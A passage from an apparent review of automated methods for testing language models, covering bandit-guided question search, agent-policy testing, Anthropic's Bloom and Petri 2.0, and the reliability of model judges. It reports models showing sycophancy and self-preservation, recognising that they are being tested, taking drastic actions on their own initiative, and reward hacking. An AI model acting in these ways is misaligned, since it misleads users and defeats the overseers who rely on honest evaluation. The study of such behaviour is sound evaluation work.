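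To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each child $v$ of a node $u$ a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of questions tried so far in the branch below $v$, $E(v)$ is the number of those that the target model failed, and $N(u)$ is the number tried below the parent $u$. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for branches the program has rarely tried, and the constant $\beta$ sets its size. Rules of this kind are common in multi-armed bandit problems, where someone must divide a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs.

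Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the program has tried 12 questions below the parent, 10 in one branch and 2 in another:

| Branch (invented numbers) | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Second | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

The program expands the second branch because two tries give little information about it. If the target model passes the next question there, that branch's score drops to about 0.80 and the program returns to the first branch. If the target model fails, the score rises to about 1.13 and the program stays on the second branch. The program uses the same rule at every step to choose between the Macro and Micro trees.

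### Questions with checkable answers

ProbeLLM uses only questions that have a definite answer, because no person is there to reject invalid proposals. The proposer can run Python code and search the web, both to write a question and to work out or verify the reference answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the target model's answer matches the reference, which is much easier than deciding what the answer should be. This restriction excludes many of the behaviors in CheckList and AdaTest, since no calculation or web search can determine, for example, whether a customer who calls the soup "not spicy" is complaining.

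Finally, GPT-5.2 describes the error in each failure, and the program groups the failures by both the question and the error description. Grouping by subject alone would put all the chemistry questions together, regardless of what went wrong. For each larger group, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, then describes the pattern. Each edge case is paired with the most similar question that the target model got right, which helps the language model avoid describing the pattern too broadly.

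One of the resulting patterns concerns database design. The target model correctly set up a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so an author's name would have to be corrected in two places. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures fit no pattern, so a developer who reads only the pattern descriptions will miss many of them.

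### What ProbeLLM's failure rates mean

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 search steps from each of five benchmarks. These cover academic knowledge, language understanding, short Python programs, common sense and popular misconceptions. Failure rates on individual benchmarks ranged from 31% to 90%. Averaged over all five, GPT-oss-20b had the lowest failure rate, at 37%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 80%. A test case cost less than 10 cents on average.

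As with AdaTest, these failure rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search keeps returning to branches that produce failures. The search also depends on the model's answers, so each model gets different questions. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though large ones are more informative. When the researchers applied the method to successive OpenAI models on four of the benchmarks, the failure rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of patterns fell from 16 to 5.

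Five annotators with training in computer science checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts on whether an answer matched its reference. When given five failures, four from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

That is a good result for an automatic system, but wrong reference answers cause false alarms, as wrong expectations do in AdaTest. If 6.4% of the references were wrong and each wrong one produced an apparent failure, they would account for about a sixth of GPT-oss-20b's failures and a twelfth of Llama's.

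The choice of proposer may matter even more. Huang and colleagues repeated the search on four benchmarks with two other proposers:

| Average failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes | Llama 3.3 70B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

They conclude that the method works with different proposers. But Llama 3.3 is the weaker of the two proposers and is unlikely to have written the harder questions. It may instead have supplied more wrong reference answers. That would also explain why the failure rate rose least for Ministral, the weakest target, since a wrong reference answer can add a failure only where the target answered correctly. The published human check isn't broken down by proposer, so it can't confirm or rule this out.

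People still supply ProbeLLM's starting questions, tools and budget, and decide which of the failure patterns it finds matter. One pattern it found for GPT-5.2 involved hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which few developers would fix first.

### How much the search rule adds

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with older tools, but not with a version that expands questions at random, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributes. Two other systems with similar rules provide some evidence on this.

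*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in assistants that answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. A language model acting as a planner reads the results so far and chooses what kind of reasoning to test next, such as remembering who said what or the order of events. A second model writes questions that a participant might ask and checks that the transcript contains the answers. A judge then scores each of the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

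The researchers keep these roles apart. They give the judge only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the planner's reasons for expecting a failure can't affect its judgment. They never give the planner the transcript, which keeps it from focusing on striking details.

They compared several versions on five transcripts, running each version three times per transcript with up to 200 questions per run:

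| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% |
| Without the bandit scores | 6.2% |
| All questions written at once, with no feedback | 4.5% |
| Kinds of reasoning chosen at random | 2.9% |

The planner made a large difference, and its advantage over random choice grew during the runs, as it should if the planner was learning from the results. Removing the bandit scores, which work much like ProbeLLM's, made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five transcripts are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the scores, but most of the gain evidently came from a language model reading the results and adjusting its plan.

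The judge is a weaker part of the method. Khairy and colleagues tested it on 90 answers that three Claude judges had rated, and then audited those ratings themselves. Measured against the audited ratings, 85% of the answers the judge flagged were failures, and it caught 81% of all the failures. But two thirds of the 90 answers were deliberately weak or damaged. In an actual search most answers are fine, so false alarms could make up a larger share of what the judge flags. People still supply the transcripts and the scoring guide, and decide what makes a question natural.

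*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, which tests customer-service agents whose rules the tester can't see. One language model first chats with the agent while posing as a customer. Another then extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. The proposer turns each rule into a test, alone or combined with one of 91 fixed instructions, such as to leave out a required piece of information.

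With 126 rules there would be 11,466 combinations, and a run tries at most 400, so a bandit algorithm chooses the instruction. Unlike the one in ProbeLLM, it favours instructions whose tests the agent passes. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent usually follows its policy, so a failure is more likely to come from a bad test. The drawback is that the algorithm also disfavours instructions that expose real faults.

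To write 50 tests for an airline agent, the system needed 52 attempts on average, compared with about 75 when it chose combinations at random. It needed fewer almost entirely because it avoided instructions that didn't fit the rule. But a version that kept its initial preferences instead of learning from results needed only about 55 attempts. Fewer of its tests were valid (84% against 92%), though the gap was smaller in the other domain where the researchers made this comparison. As with the meeting assistants, the bandit formula seems to matter less than the rest of the design.

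### When the agent supplies the expected behavior

AdaT² gets its oracle from the target, which is convenient but partly circular. If an airline agent consistently misstates a refund rule, the program will record the mistake as the expected behavior and the agent will pass.

Another language model, which could read the agents' actual rules, judged 74% to 88% of the tests valid across four domains. It agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60 tests. When the researchers ran the 1,176 tests, only 15 of the valid ones produced a failure, and the expert confirmed 12 of those failures as faults in the agent. The expert was one of the researchers and had already seen the automatic verdicts.

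The method is better suited to checking whether a later change has broken something, because the original agent's behavior is then a sensible standard. Lin and colleagues made 16 faulty copies of two agents, rewriting one rule in each copy. The tests detected all eight faults in the airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent, where one of the missed faults concerned the accepted reasons for cancelling an order. AgentEval, an earlier tool, detected five of the airline faults and two of the retail faults, with fewer than a third as many tests. People wrote AdaT²'s catalogue of 91 instructions, and someone who knows the policy still has to review the failures.

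### Starting from a written description

For behaviors such as flattery, there is neither a reference answer nor a rulebook to compare with. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, starts from a researcher's description of the behavior, along with optional example conversations and some settings. It then works in four stages:

1. A language model studies the description and writes a detailed account of what to measure and why.
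2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behavior, specifying the situation, the simulated user and the target model's instructions.
3. A model plays the user, and any tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the target model.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another step reports on the whole set.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) developed Bloom to measure how often one chosen behavior occurs and how severe it is. They contrast this with open-ended auditing, which looks for any kind of misbehavior. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

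Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviors, with 100 conversations per model in each of three repetitions. For "delusional sycophancy", the elicitation rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, ran every stage of these tests, including the judging, so the results might be biased toward Anthropic's models. Its own elicitation rate for self-preservation was nonetheless 85%, among the highest.

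Like ProbeLLM's failure rates, elicitation rates don't estimate how often users will encounter the behavior. They also change with settings such as conversation length. In a study of how much models favor themselves when making choices, changing the settings left the models' ranking largely the same. Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so Anthropic asks researchers to report the description and settings with any result.

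To check the judging, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the conversations in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75, but GPT-5 scored 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.23. With only 40 conversations, the 0.86 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. It is probably also slightly too high, because Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates on the same conversations. Since the judges differed this much, a developer who switches to another capable model as judge may get quite different results.

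A second check used ten versions of Claude, each instructed to behave oddly in a different way. Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary Claude. The exception was the version instructed to promote itself, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as much. Many of the differences were very large (the rate of defending objects, for example, rose from nearly zero to about 70%), so the check doesn't show whether Bloom can detect subtle changes.

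Anthropic says each of its four sets of tests took only a few days to plan and produce. Researchers still have to describe the behavior, read sample conversations and adjust the description until the tests measure the behavior they have in mind. They may also need to read conversations to interpret a surprising score, as in the case of self-promotion.

### Filtering thousands of candidates

Bloom writes new scenarios for each run. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead has a fixed set of tests for six behaviors that support users' control over their own decisions, such as asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 writes 3,000 candidate tests and then rates them. A program keeps the 2,000 highest-rated candidates, sorts them by meaning into 500 groups, and keeps the most central candidate in each group.

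This filter doesn't use the target models' answers, so it doesn't inflate the failure rate by discarding easy cases, as AutoTestForge's does. The final sets are also varied, with very little similarity in meaning between most pairs of tests. But the filter favours typical examples within each group, so it may remove the odd phrasings that AdaTest's users found productive. GPT-4.1 also writes the candidates it rates, so if it misunderstands a behavior, it may rate its own mistakes highly.

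People do much of the work before a model generates the first candidate test. For each behavior, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote instructions and 5 to 10 example tests. They also wrote a pool of 78 background situations to add variety, as well as the scoring guides. For instance, an assistant loses 7 of 10 points if it gives the complete solution to a student who asked for guidance. They acknowledge that such choices are debatable, since an experienced user might prefer a good guess to a clarifying question.

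The judge, OpenAI's o3, was compared with 468 crowdworkers who rated 900 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the workers' average rating was 0.58, higher than individual workers' agreement with the average of the others, which was 0.32. The low agreement among people makes it hard to say what the correct score would be.

### Models that recognise a test

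Even a valid test can mislead if the target model detects that it is being tested. Detecting the test won't help a model with arithmetic, but it may make the model less likely to deceive a user, for example, and so look safer than it is.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to reduce this effect in Petri, an open-ended auditing tool that the company released in October 2025. Petri gives an auditor model written instructions for a scenario, and the auditor plays the users and tools in a conversation with the target model. The new version adds a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target model sees it. If a move looks implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it. The researchers also revised the instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities for misbehavior appear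 later and less conspicuously.

Some clues that a scenario is a test are unavoidable, since a test of whether a model will misuse private information has to give it private information, even if that looks unusual. The classifier is supposed to remove only avoidable clues, such as inconsistent replies from tools, but it sometimes removes too much or too little.

On Claude models, the two measures together lowered the rate of recognition by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revised instructions alone. The researchers could count only cases in which a model said that it was being tested. They expect silent recognition to fall too, but have no concrete evidence of how much.

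For most models, the rate of misbehavior stayed about the same. This doesn't show that recognition is harmless, because much of it remained and the changes also altered the tests. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave now that it was less obvious, which is a likely reason for the drop. A lower score could therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

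A more direct way to make a test realistic is to use material from actual deployments. In another Anthropic study, the auditor received system prompts, tool definitions and code from these deployments. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, this raised the audits' average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of hacking. Anthropic has since released an add-on that runs Petri's tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. It has also built Bloom into Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

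Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and people helped create all of them. For writing more, Anthropic recommends collecting ideas from real incidents and from colleagues, trying rough drafts on a few models, and reading the conversations to see whether the auditor did what the writer intended.

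## Which judgments still need a person

Testing with these tools requires deciding what behavior to test, whether each proposed test is valid, whether the target model's output is wrong, whether the failure matters, and when to stop. The tools divide these decisions differently between people and programs.

| Decision | CheckList | AdaTest | ProbeLLM | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Person, from a list of capabilities | Person, with suggested topics | Search program, from questions a person supplies | Person describes the behavior, model invents scenarios |
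| Is the test valid? | Person, once per template | Person, test by test | Proposer, using code and web searches | Person, from sample conversations |
| Is the output wrong? | Label or relation set by the person | Topic's expectation, checked by the person | GPT-5.2, using a reference answer | Judge model |
| Does the failure matter? | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| When to stop | Person | Person | Fixed budget | Fixed number of conversations |

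### Choosing what to test

Models are good at suggesting things to test. Weaver's lists contained 91% of the concepts that people had identified without it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), eight of nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well a model's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Choosing among the suggestions is harder to leave to a model.

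The practitioners were using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

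Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that picks criteria without human input. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly flagged 39% of the good outputs. On notes from medical calls, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and labelled the outputs themselves, which may have favoured it.

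The practitioners also changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. The task was to extract well-known names from tweets. Two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

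Two practitioners wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that "Nike" should not be extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other only wanted the symbol removed. The tool gave both the same code, which checked for the symbol and so suited only the second. Even a more capable model would have had to ask them what they meant.

A study of nine people with at most 40 minutes each can't show how long criteria keep changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people changed them in response to the particular outputs they saw. If they are right, a test suite that starts from a written description needs someone to read outputs and revise the description, as Bloom's developers do, and then to regrade earlier outputs.

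People may not need to grade many outputs to convey what they want. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied automatic judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a topic. Sixteen human labels per topic clearly improved the judges' agreement with people, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The written guidelines probably hadn't made the boundaries between grades clear.

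A company's own documents can also suggest what to test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found 56 safety claims in the documentation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 could be tested by sending the model inputs, and an existing benchmark covered only 17 of the 29. Their program for picking out relevant sections found 10 of the 15 that people had identified. The five it missed contained no claims usable in their main test.

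### Checking that a test is valid

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid software tests written by language models and found that 28 checked for behavior that was not in the specification. Another 15 were based on a misreading of the description's logic. A program can filter out some invalid tests by comparing them with independently generated code, but this is less reliable when the description is unclear.

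Even human experts write invalid tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

When the target model is strong, mistakes in the test or its grading can account for nearly all the apparent failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent failures came from errors in the question, the reference answer or the automatic grading. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

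For another benchmark in the study, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one, while the grader stayed the same. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which shows the effect of the invalid tests alone. When a strong model fails the same test every time, it makes sense to check the test first. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traced more than half of the failures on most of the older benchmarks it studied to faulty labels, but it also found real failures on questions that leading models consistently got wrong.

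For metamorphic tests, a person can check each relation instead of each test. In *LLMORPH* (2026), the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Cho and colleagues suggest starting with relations that find many failures and raise few false alarms. A tester could read a small sample from each relation and drop the relations that raise the most false alarms, although a relation that works for one task may not work for another.

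### Deciding whether an output is wrong

The accuracy of model judges depends heavily on what they judge. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), the 32 judges supplied with one benchmark had accuracies of 54% to 84%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers on a general benchmark, but averaged only 71% on a set of preferences about safety.

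Task difficulty can also affect how reliable model judges are. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared model judges with a program that scored how AI agents used software tools. In one set of results, GPT-5's agreement with the program fell from 87% on easy tasks to 73% on hard ones. The drop was smaller, from 86% to 77%, when GPT-5 also had a correct solution to compare with. On expert finance tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a detailed scoring guide raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still rated the work too highly.

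Even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. With $r$ for the target model's failure rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{0.9r}{0.9r + 0.05(1-r)}$$

| Per 10,000 outputs (invented numbers) | Target fails 20% | Target fails 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
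| Correct outputs flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are real | 82% | 15% |
| Real failures missed | 200 | 10 |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but the better target produces far more correct outputs that could be wrongly flagged than failures that could be caught. Unchecked flags therefore become less reliable as target models improve. For 82% of flags to be real when the target fails only 1% of the time, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of correct outputs, instead of 5%.

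A search like AdaTest's helps because it raises the failure rate among the tests. If it raised the rate from 1% to 10%, two thirds of the flags would be real failures. But a search guided by the judge's flags will also move towards outputs that the judge misjudges.

Real judges can have higher false-alarm rates than the one in the example. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with those of two of the researchers. The judge rightly marked 27.1% of all answers as incorrect and wrongly marked another 10.8%, often because they were accurate but not specific enough. It missed errors in only 0.9% of answers. About 72% of its flags were therefore correct, but that share depends on how often the model is wrong, and GPT-4o was wrong on 28% of the questions. If the judge had the same error rates on a model that was wrong on 1%, only about 6% of its flags would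 be correct.

Moshood and colleagues checked 312 automatically flagged failures by hand and confirmed 19. Some of the false alarms came from invalid tests rather than wrong verdicts, so a better judge would have prevented only some of them.

### Failures the judge misses

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The main problem was missed failures. People confirmed 23 separate defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic pass/fail check flagged none of them.

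The judge model wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all of its notes about faulty carts and order confirmations under tone of voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken fixed rule. A better judge model would not have helped unless a person changed the scoring categories and made the check use the scores.

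If a developer needs only the overall failure rate, a few hundred human labels can correct for the judge's errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. With $F$ for the share of outputs flagged, $s$ for the share of real failures the judge catches and $a$ for its false-alarm rate,

$$r = \frac{F - a}{s - a}$$

In the invented example with the better target, the judge flags 5.85% of the outputs, and the formula gives the correct failure rate of 1%. But if the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than double the correct rate. A false-alarm rate estimated from 200 correct outputs would typically be off by 1.5 points, which is more than the failure rate. The correction also can't show which flagged outputs are real failures, and it doesn't work for a check that never flags anything.

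Extra automatic verdicts don't necessarily make the estimate more precise. *The RAT* (2026) supplemented 200 human-labelled samples with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. The model raised so many false alarms that even large numbers of its verdicts could not replace a modest number of human labels.

### What reference answers and extra judges can replace

The case for replacing human judges is strongest on tasks with checkable answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), 11 people made 3,212 judgments of whether an answer matched a reference and agreed with an automatic judge 97.5% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 automatic judges with access to reference answers, and 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ProbeLLM's annotators accepted every sampled verdict on whether an answer matched its reference.

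For such tasks, it is better for a person to check the reference answers than the outputs, because a reference answer checked once can be used to test every model. A program can also compute some reference answers. But many behaviors have no reference answer, and Bloom's judges, which have to work without one, varied widely in their agreement with people.

Several judges can also vote, but this helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, they provide about as much information as

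$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 on the general benchmark, which makes them worth about 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, hardly better than one judge alone. On the safety preferences, it was only 68% accurate, slightly below their average individual accuracy.

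In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine somewhat older models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. They disagreed with one another on 68% of the items, and when they were unanimous, they still differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened.

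Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel would probably do better on clearer ones. But even on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 judges.

### When people disagree

Some of the judges' apparent errors occur where people don't agree on the answer. If 70 of 100 people call a sentence negative and 30 call it neutral, any single label will contradict at least 30 of them. A judge can learn to predict the majority's label, but that doesn't make the minority wrong. It also matters who is in the majority, because people accepted political test sentences from their own side twice as often as those from the other side.

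Even careful annotators often disagree. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers checked the labels on 500 Luxembourgish sentences and agreed on 414. The three people who checked the 312 flagged failures had a kappa of 0.557, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When a target model fails only 1% of the time, a few contested labels per hundred can outnumber its real failures.

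People agree more often on narrower questions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used pairs of answers chosen mostly because people disagreed about them. Two people picked the same overall winner in 246 of 396 comparisons, or 62%. When they compared single attributes, they agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons, or 92%. Many of them apparently saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently. A model judge could therefore make the narrow comparisons, but the developer would still have to decide how much each attribute counts.

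Other cases, such as many that testers mark "Not sure" in AdaTest++, need a decision about the task itself from someone with the authority to make it.

### Deciding what matters and when to stop

Developers still have to decide which failures to fix first, because none of these tools ranks them by priority. Bloom's scores come closest, but they measure how strongly a behavior appears, not how much harm it would do. Product practitioners disagree on whether to start with the most common failures or the most severe. One participant in the EvalGen study wanted a separate tolerance for each criterion, because failures were acceptable on some criteria, while others "must absolutely pass".

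A judge can easily miss what makes a failure serious. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through an order and then asked to confirm the order anyway. How dangerous this was depended on what was already in the cart, but the judge classified the problem as one of tone of voice. A model might rank such cases well if a developer added a category for allergies, but there is little evidence on this, and someone would first have to think of the category.

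People often stop testing for reasons unrelated to the target model. EvalGen has a button labelled "I'm Tired", and some participants stopped after 10 grades while others continued for up to 10 minutes. A program can apply a stopping rule more consistently, such as testing until 300 random, valid cases in a row pass. But a person still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and which inputs the cases should represent.

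The person who decides to stop testing should also avoid overstating the result. Moshood and colleagues could test nine of the safety claims and found no confirmed failure for three, which they reported as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified.

### How much a person has to read

A judge that defers when it is unsure lets people read some of the outputs rather than all or none of them. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, estimated a judge's confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with sample verdicts from a different person, and measuring how much its answers agreed. They then used 500 human-labelled items to set a confidence threshold that would keep agreement with people above a chosen level.

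To reach 80% agreement on chatbot answers, the system decided 79% of the items and left the rest undecided. To reach 90% agreement on summaries, it decided 56%. The judges were older models choosing between two answers, so current models may be able to decide more.

The table gives rough estimates of how much a person would read out of 10,000 outputs.

| Approach | What the person reads | Share | What can slip through |
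|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 5 sentences from each template of 200 | 2.5% | Mislabelled sentences nobody read |
| AdaTest's loop | Top 10 of every 100 proposals | 10% | Failures with low scores |
| One judge, as in the invented example | Every flag | 22% if the target fails 20%, 6% if it fails 1% | A tenth of real failures |
| Judge that defers | 500 labelled items and all undecided ones | 25% for 80% agreement, 47% for 90% | Up to 20% or 10% of the judge's verdicts |
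| Nine judges | Items on which they disagree | 68% in Kohli's study, less on clearer items | 9% of unanimous verdicts |
| Reference answers, 6.4% of them wrong | Every apparent failure | 7% if the target fails 1% | Wrong answers that match a wrong reference |

Annotators found that 6.4% of the reference answers in ProbeLLM's output were wrong. At that rate, if the target model failed 1% of the time, only about one in eight apparent failures would be real, so a person would still have to read them all.

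The Luxembourgish sentences took each annotator six hours, or about 43 seconds per sentence. At that speed, one person could check the 585 flags for the better target in about seven hours, while reading all 10,000 outputs would take 120 hours. Long conversations would take much longer.

Someone who reads only flagged outputs will never see the failures the judge missed, so a random sample of the outputs it passed is worth reading too. In the example with the better target, a sample of 300 would include one of the ten missed failures only about a quarter of the time. But if the check were broken and flagged nothing, as at the coffee company, a sample of that size would include at least one failure 95% of the time.
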